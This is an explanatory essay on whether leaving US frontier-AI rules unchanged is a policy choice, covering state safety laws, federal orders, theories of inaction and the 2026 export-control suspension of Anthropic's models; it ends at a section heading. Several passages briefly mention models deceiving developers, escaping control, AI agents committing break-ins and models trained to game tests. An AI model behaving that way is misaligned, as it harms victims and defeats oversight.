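# Leaving AI rules unchanged: whether it is a policy choice, and what it does to safety at frontier developers

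## What rules apply to frontier AI, and what would leaving them unchanged mean?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence of its time. A single frontier model can write software, summarise a contract and work through a chemistry problem. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, and states have moved ahead without one, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. President Trump has resisted adding federal rules. In September 2026 he dismissed calls for new guardrails and said that he was himself a sufficient one, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Leaving the rules unchanged would still leave a frontier developer in the United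 States subject to several sets of rules, including some scheduled to take effect later.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, a more precise criterion than "most capable". A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months to perform that many. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, uses both thresholds.

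Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. California's legislators acknowledged this in their bill's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

### What a guardrail is

In this debate, a guardrail is a rule or enforceable duty meant to limit the harm an AI system can do. The definition excludes unenforceable promises and a president's good judgement. The duties discussed most often are testing, auditing and incident reporting.

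California indirectly requires large frontier developers to test what their models can do. Each developer must publish a document describing how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and must then comply with that document. The developer therefore chooses its own tests but must carry them out. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, for instance because the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments and their results.

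From January 1, 2028, the Illinois Act requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the Act's requirements on safety documents and disclosure. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. No other state had mandated such audits before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

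California and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the authorities. California gives them 15 days after discovering an incident, and Illinois gives them 72 hours after they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In both, loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Under these rules, a developer might therefore not have to report an AI agent's break-in if it hurts nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage.

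### The layers of rules in December 2026

General law applies to a frontier developer as it does to any other business. People harmed by its product can sue it, federal statutes on computer crime and wire fraud cover its conduct, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies, the law firm Baker Botts reported in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It is less clear how well liability law fits harm done by an autonomous AI agent. Baker Botts noted that the White House has tasked its new Super Intelligence Force with considering whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account. General law also works mostly after harm has occurred, and none of it sets a test that a model must pass before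 release.

Federal executive measures specific to frontier AI are largely voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), to create a scheme in which developers may give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence. In September technology companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal and external reviews, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but Baker Botts found no formal enforcement mechanism in it. The government has since taken a somewhat harder tone. In October the Super Intelligence Force began a 120-day review and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's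 *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). In November the Justice Department set up its own task force against foreign actors, criminal organisations and fraudsters who exploit American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

The binding safety duties for frontier AI come from similar state laws in California, New York and Illinois. New York's legislators replaced the original text of their law, and the statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches California's almost word for word. Only California's safety duties already apply. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the state attorney general will enforce it, and private citizens cannot sue under it. The Illinois Act takes effect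 the same day, and its audits begin a year later. None of these laws imposes heavy regulation. Committee staff in the California Assembly described SB 53, the California law, as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The EU's AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in the EU. Parts of the Act require developers to assess and disclose how they identify, evaluate and manage risks, much as the California and New York laws do, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

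The last layer is the companies' own safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and which safeguards it applies if it finds them. The California Legislature found in 2025 that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported on them consistently or sufficiently. SB 53 made the frameworks enforceable in California but left their content largely to the companies. A large developer may still rewrite its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company can therefore weaken its safeguards without any change in public rules.

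### Three meanings of "no new rules"

"No new rules" can mean that a government adds nothing, that it removes what exists, or that it stops other authorities from acting.

Regulatory restraint is a government's choice not to add rules that it could add. President Trump took this position in September despite warnings from technology executives, as CBS News reported in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Congress could add rules through the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress passes no AI bill, each existing layer of rules will stay as it is, but developers' obligations will still grow because the New York and Illinois duties begin on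 dates that those states have already set.

Removing an existing rule takes a decision to repeal or revoke it. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Trump administration revoked it on its first day in office, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. States can remove rules too. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objected that the change removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

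Blocking other authorities mostly means preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws, and he cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on how companies develop models, as Gold (2026) reported in *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*. Congress has not done so far. In July 2025 the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, a vote that Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counted among the industry's setbacks. Blocking is also the least passive of the three, because a preemption statute would itself be a new rule about who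 may regulate.

A politician could describe three different outcomes as "no new rules". Suppose a developer has trained a model above the 10^26 line, earns $2 billion a year and expects its first Illinois audit in 2028. If every government leaves its rules unchanged, the audit goes ahead. If Illinois repeals only its audit requirement, the company no longer needs an auditor, but it still publishes its framework and reports incidents in all three states. If Congress bars states from regulating model development and imposes no federal duty instead, the company no longer faces the audit, the framework duty or the incident deadlines, and no state can restore them. The company's European duties would remain in all three cases, and so would general law unless Congress drafted the ban very broadly.

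Federal preemption of state AI laws need not leave a gap in the rules. The FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors introduced it, would set federal duties and bar states from imposing new ones on the same subjects. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), one sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, has since been reworking the bill so that it would displace only weaker state laws. Illinois legislators took a gentler approach to avoiding a gap. Morrison Foerster explained that a developer that meets an equivalent or stricter federal standard will count as compliant in Illinois, provided the federal regime includes independent audits.

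A government that combines these moves has a deregulatory stance, which is broader than restraint. The Trump administration fits this description, having revoked an order, declined to add binding duties and tried to limit state regulation. But an administration can refuse to write general rules and still put heavy pressure on individual companies, so "hands-off" would be the wrong term. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in June 2026 AI executives who had backed the president's deregulatory agenda were complaining that his ad hoc interventions amounted to a crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

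Leaving AI rules unchanged raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether a government that declines to add rules has made a policy choice that it should have to defend as it would a new regulation. The answer depends on what officials could have done, what they knew and how one ought to compare acting with waiting. The second is whether developers test less, publish less or loosen their safety frameworks when they expect no federal rule. Answering that requires evidence about what companies did.

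Whether leaving the rules unchanged is a policy choice is a separate question from how it affects safety. Federal restraint might be a deliberate policy and still change nothing inside the companies, because California law, EU law and the fear of lawsuits keep them careful. Or officials might never have decided anything, and developers might still become less careful. These other pressures also make the evidence hard to interpret, since a developer that keeps testing while the federal government holds back may be doing so because California requires it to follow its own framework.

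## Is a decision not to act a policy?

The best-known definition of public policy is "whatever governments choose to do or not to do", from Dye's textbook *Understanding Public Policy* (2013, first published in 1972). By that standard, President Trump had a policy on AI guardrails when he declined to add any in September 2026. But the definition also seems to give President Eisenhower a policy on frontier AI, because his government did nothing about it, even though the technology did not yet exist.

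Dye deliberately kept the definition broad. Other political scientists had argued that a policy must have a goal. He answered that people can observe what a government does and leaves undone, but can't be sure whether a particular action has a goal or what that goal is. He also thought inaction could affect society as much as action.

The usual objection to Dye's definition is that it makes everything a policy. Regonini (2015), in *Governmentalities without policy capacity*, pointed out that under this definition every government produces policy automatically. She contrasted it with a stricter 1975 definition by the political scientist James Anderson, in which policy is "a purposive course of action" for dealing with a problem. Bromfield, in *Critical policy studies*, objected instead that Dye's definition explains very little about why governments choose as they do.

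Dye's word "choose" may answer the objection about Eisenhower, who never chose to leave frontier AI alone, but choices not to act are hard to identify. They may leave no statute or budget line, so an outsider can't easily tell a president who weighed a testing rule and rejected it from one who never heard of the idea. Dye's doubts about inferring officials' goals apply here too. *Conceptualizing Public Policy* (Howlett and Cashore, 2014) uses a somewhat narrower scope, concentrating on government decisions to change or maintain some part of the status quo. That excludes Eisenhower, but it is still hard to know when someone has made a decision.

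### Which omissions count

*Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and ’t Hart, 2019) defines policy inaction as policymakers not intervening on an issue that is, or could be, within their jurisdiction when plausible interventions are available. The inaction need not be intentional, so the category is wider than deliberate policy and includes cases where a government never made a decision.

The word "plausible" keeps the category from covering everything a government doesn't do. McConnell and ’t Hart borrowed a "possibility principle" from the social scientists James Mahoney and Gary Goertz, who had used it to decide which non-events are worth studying. An analyst considers what the government could realistically have done and sets aside extreme and unprecedented options. For example, if a government lets its social services shrink by never raising their budget in line with inflation, that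 is inaction, because it could plausibly have raised the budget. Its failure to abolish all social services overnight without warning does not count as inaction, because there was never a remote chance of it.

Under this principle, inaction on AI counts as a policy for any recent American government, but not for Eisenhower's. A federal duty to report serious AI incidents is plainly a plausible intervention, because California already has such a duty and members of Congress have proposed one. A worldwide ban on computer chips isn't plausible, so a government doesn't have to explain why it hasn't imposed one. People will disagree about cases in between. Requiring every developer to get a licence before training a model might look extreme one year and ordinary the next, especially after a serious accident.

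Jurisdiction can also be disputed. McConnell and ’t Hart included matters that the public and other political actors regard as a government's responsibility, even where its formal powers are weak. Their example is a government whose citizen is put on trial in another country. It can't legally stop the trial but could still use diplomatic channels. Similarly, a state governor who can't regulate a developer based abroad may still be able to refuse to buy its products.

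They also allowed for governments that act on one part of an issue and hold back on another. A government might reform unemployment benefits and pay for retraining while creating no jobs itself. Similarly, an administration that runs a voluntary testing scheme can truthfully deny that it is "doing nothing" about frontier models, but it is still inactive on mandatory testing, and that inaction should be judged separately.

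### Five reasons for doing nothing

McConnell and ’t Hart sorted inaction into five types by what drives it. An example of inaction is a government that has heard calls for mandatory incident reports and has not required them.

A government's inaction is *calculated* if officials consciously chose to refuse or wait for strategic or tactical reasons, perhaps to see how well California's reporting system worked first. It is *ideological* if it comes from conviction, such as a belief that markets should discipline careless companies. McConnell and 't Hart's example is Johan Rudolph Thorbecke, the nineteenth-century Dutch prime minister, who held that the state had no role in shaping the arts and kept his governments out of them.

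The inaction is *imposed* if officials want the rule but accept that they can't get it past a powerful opponent, such as a hostile Senate. It is *reluctant* if they lack the means to make the rule work, for example because no agency employs anyone who could understand the reports. It is *inadvertent* if the idea never properly reached them. Staff may have softened bad news before passing it on, or officials may have been paying attention to other things. McConnell and ’t Hart cited research that found the CIA was still thinking in Cold War terms before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and was unable to act on the threat from al-Qaeda.

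Only calculated and ideological inaction are clearly choices against the rule. An official whose inaction is imposed has made a tactical choice not to fight and may well support the rule. The types are hard to tell apart from outside, and McConnell and 't Hart warned that people will argue over which label fits. For example, a government that gives way to a lobby can look reluctant, although it has also deliberately taken the easiest path.

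In *'Why don't they do something about it?'*, Hudson (2021) applied the five types of inaction to the British government and found it hard to tell whether its inaction during the COVID-19 pandemic was calculated or inadvertent. Ministers said they were waiting for scientific data, yet they often ignored what the data implied. He could rule out a lack of power or means to act at home, because Parliament had given ministers enormous powers in 2020. A government's motives usually aren't public, so a good way to start is to check its powers, which are set out in public laws.

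Hudson also showed that the real reason for a calculated delay may be one that officials wouldn't give at the time. He cited the former chancellor George Osborne, who admitted that fixing social care for the elderly and disabled was very unpopular and that putting it off was politically easier.

Inaction is not necessarily bad. McConnell and ’t Hart saw no reason to prefer action in general, and noted that governments have to ignore most problems most of the time because their attention is limited. Waiting can be wise when evidence is poor or a conflict hasn't settled. The typology helps explain why a government did nothing, but judging whether it was right requires a separate argument.

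### Keeping a question off the table

A government can also avoid having to refuse a request by making sure nobody asks for a decision. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz studied this in the 1960s. Their colleagues mostly measured power by who won public disputes, but Bachrach and Baratz thought this missed the people powerful enough to prevent disputes from arising. In *Power and Poverty* (1970), which drew on anti-poverty campaigns in Baltimore, they defined "nondecisions" as decisions that suppress or thwart a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. The methods range from threats to procedural moves, such as sending a demand to a committee that will never report.

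A nondecision is something people do. For example, a legislator might draft a bill on AI audits, and a committee chair might promise a developer that it won't advance and then never schedule a hearing. The legislature would have no recorded position on audits, but the chair would have made a choice about them that an analyst who looked only at votes would miss.

Power can keep an issue off the agenda even without a move like the chair's. Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). East Chicago, Indiana, adopted air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the dominance of one company, U.S. Steel. He argued that its reputation for power discouraged people in Gary from raising the subject, although the company did little to fight the controls.

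Critics replied that this makes the theory very hard to disprove. If silence is evidence of hidden power, then the silence on any subject counts as evidence, even when nobody cares about the subject. Crenson's comparison partly addresses the criticism, because East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary might have done. A claim about a nondecision on AI needs similar support, such as a draft bill that someone buried or a comparable state that acted. Without that, lack of interest is the explanation that assumes less.

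### When the rule stays still and the world moves

The political scientist Jacob Hacker used the term "policy drift" for a change in what a policy achieves without any major change in the policy itself. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), he argued that American social programmes had come to protect people less well, even though Congress had kept most of them formally intact, because they had not kept up with changes in jobs and families. The federal minimum wage is a simple example of drift. It reached $7.25 an hour in July 2009, and by mid-2025 inflation had reduced its purchasing power by about a third, although Congress had not voted to cut it.

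Reporting rules for AI could drift in the same way. Suppose that in one year AI agents carry out two break-ins that injure nobody and each cause $5 million in losses. Both fall far below the billion-dollar threshold in California's law, so the authorities may not hear about this $10 million of harm. Two years later, the law is unchanged, but the agents are much more capable and carry out 200 such break-ins. No single incident comes near the threshold, so developers may still have nothing to report, even though the harm now totals $1 billion.

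The law's computation threshold could drift too, covering fewer dangerous models as training methods improve. Suppose that this year it takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. That is above California's threshold of 10^26, so the model's developer has duties as a frontier developer. If better training methods halve the required computation every year, after four years the same capability needs only 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the threshold. A company that trains that model and nothing larger would not have those duties, though the biggest companies would probably stay covered because they would be training larger models.

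Drift can also make a rule stricter. If computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train above the 10^26 threshold, and some of their models will no longer be unusual or especially dangerous. The threshold could thus become too loose for some developers and too strict for others at the same time. People who want to preserve the effects of AI rules, rather than their text, would need to amend the rules fairly often.

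Drift looks like inadvertent inaction when nobody has noticed the change. Hacker was mainly interested in cases where politicians could see the widening gap and either declined to close it or stopped others from doing so. California's SB 53 makes such a gap harder for legislators to miss, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to recommend any updates. If the department recommends a lower threshold and the legislature does nothing, the resulting drift will be much closer to a choice.

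### Can a government simply omit to act?

Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. Someone who pushes a stranger into a river has done something worse than a passer-by who fails to pull him out. If the same is true of governments, a government that adds no AI rules is responsible for less than one that adds a bad rule.

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), the law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule denied that governments can rely on the distinction between acting and failing to act. Some economists had recently claimed that executions deter murder, and one study estimated that each execution prevented about 18 murders. Sunstein and Vermeule argued that if such figures are right, a state can't excuse the extra murders by saying that it merely failed to prevent them, while an execution would be its own act.

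They reasoned that a passer-by may have no connection to the drowning man, whereas a government is already involved in how its citizens treat one another. It decides what to forbid, how severely to punish it and where to send the police. Each combination of these choices is a policy that leads to a different number of deaths, and none of them counts as doing nothing. They added that even if one could distinguish a government's acts from its omissions, it would be hard to see why the distinction should matter morally for an institution whose job includes protecting people.

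In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies didn't show whether capital punishment raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. This removes Sunstein and Vermeule's premise about deterrence but doesn't affect their claim about governments, since they had made their conclusion conditional on the deterrence figures.

The claim that inaction is a policy fits AI rather well. A government with no testing rule still enforces the contracts under which a developer rents computers, and it still protects the developer's trade secrets, which may include the results of safety tests. It has also decided, through liability law, who pays when a model causes harm. A testing rule would therefore change a legal arrangement the government already maintains.

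Carol Steiker, another law professor, replied to Sunstein and Vermeule in 2005 that one can oppose executions without relying on the distinction between acts and omissions. A state that executes someone kills on purpose, and she considered this a distinct kind of wrong whatever its effect on the murder rate. Her reply matters much less for AI, where the proposed act is usually something like requiring a company to file a report, which nobody thinks is a grave wrong in itself.

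A more relevant reply starts from liberty. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that leaving people free is the default and that coercion always needs a special justification. A government coerces companies when it backs a testing rule with fines, but not when it declines to write the rule. The regulator should therefore have to justify the rule first. Requiring a government to justify every rule it hasn't written would also be impractical, because the task would never end.

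Defenders of Sunstein and Vermeule can answer that the default is coercive as well. The economist and lawyer Robert Hale argued in 1923 that a property owner can exclude everyone else only because the state will use force on the owner's behalf. Similarly, if a developer refuses to show outsiders its test results, the law protects that refusal.

Hale's point is correct, but it doesn't defeat Feinberg's presumption. Even if both arrangements involve some coercion, a new duty adds a burden on an identifiable company, and it seems reasonable to ask why. The presumption requires supporters of the duty to give their reasons first, but abstaining is still a choice. Feinberg accepted that preventing harm to other people is a good reason for coercion, so once someone has made a plausible case that a model endangers people who never agreed to the risk, a government that abstains owes a reply. How strong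 the reply must be depends on the baseline used for comparison and on whether people judge omissions too leniently, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

### How American law treats a refusal

American judges have had to consider a version of this argument because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies work, counts a "failure to act" as a kind of agency action. But the Supreme Court has treated some failures to act very differently from others.

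In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing death by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions, and the agency refused. The Court held that judges should presume they can't review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action, because the agency knows more than a court about where to spend its limited money and staff. The Court also observed that an agency that refuses to act generally isn't using coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, which is close to Feinberg's point. Congress can overcome the presumption by writing enforcement guidelines into a statute. The Court left open whether judges could review a general policy so extreme that the agency had abandoned its legal duties.

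In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmentalists complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land it had a duty to preserve. The Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to act only where the law requires it to take a specific, discrete step. A broad duty to preserve the land wasn't enough, because the bureau had discretion over how to do it. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, also distinguished denying a request, which is an act, from leaving something undone without rejecting a request.

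This distinction had become important by *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had refused a petition from several groups to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. It believed it lacked the authority, and added that regulation would be unwise at the time even if it had that authority. Its reasons included the government's existing voluntary programmes and the risk of weakening the president's bargaining position with developing countries. The Supreme Court found by five votes to four that the EPA did have the authority and that judges could review its refusal, though with great deference. It rejected the EPA's policy reasons because they had nothing to do with whether the gases endangered public health or welfare, which was the question the agency had to consider under the Clean Air Act. The Court required the EPA to give reasons based on the statute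 but did not order it to regulate.

Together, the cases make the form of a request affect what a court will do when an agency doesn't act. Suppose a consumer group wants the FTC to deal with break-ins by AI agents, and the FTC does not act, which leaves developers as free as before. If the group asked the FTC to sue one developer and the FTC declined, a court will probably not review the refusal. If it petitioned for a general rule on reporting break-ins, the FTC must briefly explain any denial, and a court can review the explanation. If the FTC never answers, the group may be able to get a court order requiring an answer, but not one requiring the FTC to grant its request.

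The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to Congress, and the Supreme Court decided in 1992 that it doesn't apply to the president either, so neither has to explain to a court why it has proposed no AI rule. Congress has passed no AI statute comparable to the Clean Air Act, so judges would often have little basis for evaluating an agency's reasons. A refusal that courts can't review can still be a policy, because *Heckler* was about what judges are competent to supervise, and the Food and Drug Administration had decided not to act in that case.

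### A test for deliberate inaction

To decide whether a refusal such as President Trump's in September 2026 is a policy that its maker should have to defend, it helps to ask whether there was a realistic alternative, whether the government considered it, and whether the government gave a reason for refusing it.

An alternative is live if the government in question could realistically have adopted it. A drafted bill is good evidence of this, as is a working rule in a similar jurisdiction. Each institution needs a separate assessment, because Congress can require audits of AI models, while a president may only be able to propose or sign such a law.

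A hearing, an internal memo or a public answer to a direct question might show that officials considered the alternative. Anyone who knew about a proposal and kept it off the agenda should also count as having considered it. Otherwise the test would exclude the committee chair who kept the audit bill off the agenda, even though this is the behavior Bachrach and Baratz described.

To answer the third question, outsiders only need to check whether the government gave a reason and whether that reason addressed the proposal. They don't need to know what the government was really trying to achieve, which Dye was right to say they can't be sure of. "We will wait for a year of California's incident reports" is a reason that others can examine and later hold the government to. A general dislike of regulation is also a reason, but it explains much less about why this particular rule would be a mistake.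 The test doesn't show that a stated reason is good, or that it is sincere, as Osborne's candour about social care should remind us.

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the refusal is a policy even in Anderson's strict sense, and it is fair to ask its makers to defend it. If officials considered a live alternative and rejected it without a reason, they still made a decision, and it is fair to criticise them for not having a reason. If they never considered it, their inaction was not a policy, but they may still be to blame for not looking, particularly if people had warned them.

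A decision not to act also goes out of date. A government that rejected a reporting rule when AI agents could barely use a web browser hasn't thereby considered one for agents that can break into companies' computer systems. If it wants to call leaving the rules alone a deliberate policy, it has to reconsider that decision when the technology changes.

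## What have governments decided about AI rules since 2025?

Since January 2025 the US federal government has repealed one set of AI safety duties, tried several times to block state laws, and written no binding general rules for frontier developers. But it has restricted particular models when officials thought them dangerous. One could call this regulating by discretion, since officials impose conditions on one company without a general rule about when they will do so.

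### Repeal, and the first attempts to block the states

In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted.

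Three days after revoking President Biden's AI order in January 2025, President Trump told officials to undo any agency actions taken under it that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. These steps removed existing policy, but less than he later suggested. In the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". But the Commerce Department never finalized the rule for regular reporting that it had proposed in September 2024.

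In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. The margin makes the opposition look firmer than it was, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted with the majority after a compromise collapsed. The moratorium also included no federal safety duties, so the vote is poor evidence of how senators would vote on a bill that combined the two. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed.

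In December 2025, President Trump turned to an executive order (EO 14365). A president can't cancel a state law by order, so this one relies on indirect pressure. Besides setting up the task force to challenge state laws and restricting broadband money, Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" laws. He told other agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its AI law while receiving the money. He also asked the head of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

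The order's stated aim was a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In practice, it was an attempt to block state laws, since its measures against them had deadlines of one to three months, while the standard depended mostly on Congress.

The results of the federal push against state AI laws look modest so far. By June 2026 the push had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue. The Justice Department did join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Colorado's legislators had postponed that law once already, before the federal order was issued, so federal pressure may not have been decisive when they replaced it in May 2026.

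In a four-page framework released in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026). The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) also advised Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI. The framework changed no rules, because only Congress could act on it.

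### A testing scheme with unpublished terms

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Mythos, only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before others could use the model to hack. Some administration officials talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. The White House dropped that idea from both versions of the order it later drafted, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

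President Trump was due to sign the first version of the executive order on May 21 but put off the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump also said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI, according to the newsletter writer binarybreakaway (2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

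He signed a second version on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identified two notable differences from the draft. The government would see a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, down from 90 in the draft, though some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the scheme's designers had to consult.

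According to the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might fall outside it. The scheme is voluntary, so the June order added a procedure that developers are not required to follow.

Officials finished the scheme by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a government briefing on August 4, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the scheme.

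There is a decent case for keeping the tests secret, because a list of hacking tasks would help hostile governments, and developers could train their models to score well or badly on those tasks. But those reasons don't explain withholding the terms on confidentiality or on how the government picks trusted partners. Semafor pointed out that a company left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to join. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how demanding the scheme is for companies that join.

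### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

On June 12, ten days after President Trump signed the voluntary scheme, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use.

The directive was an export control. These controls usually stop companies from sending sensitive goods or technology abroad without a licence, but American law can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The directive covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

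The US order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, and said it had to do so to be sure of complying. Online services often don't know their users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they now need controls to check users' nationality.

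The directive caused the suspension, since Anthropic would have kept both models running without it. Anthropic's choice of how to comply determined how broad the suspension was. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and the company announced the shutdown the same day, so it may not have had a narrower option ready.

It is harder to say whether the government had good grounds for blocking Fable. It acted after a trusted partner reported a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that the government had given it only verbal evidence. In late June the administration had still not publicly explained why it was blocking Fable, according to *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to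 Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026).

Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. The controls had lasted 18 days. *Anthropic Export Controls*, published by a small news outlet called The AZB, cites a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the terms. It reports that Anthropic promised to do more to find security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity involving its models, and to cooperate on the security of future releases. The Commerce Department kept the right to require licences again if the company failed to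 meet those commitments.

If that account is right, Anthropic now has something like an incident-reporting duty. It applies only to Anthropic, came out of a private negotiation, and lasts as long as officials want it to. This is the clearest case in the federal record of officials adding a rule at their own discretion. The June 2 order did not authorise mandatory licences, but officials could still use export law to much the same effect.

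The administration treated OpenAI more gently. It asked the company to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI complied but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government's actions amounted to "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". His role under Biden gave him an obvious interest in saying so. But Paul Lekas, of a trade group that represents some of the leading AI companies, also told Politico that the industry needed a formal process instead of one-off decisions.

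### What President Trump refused in September

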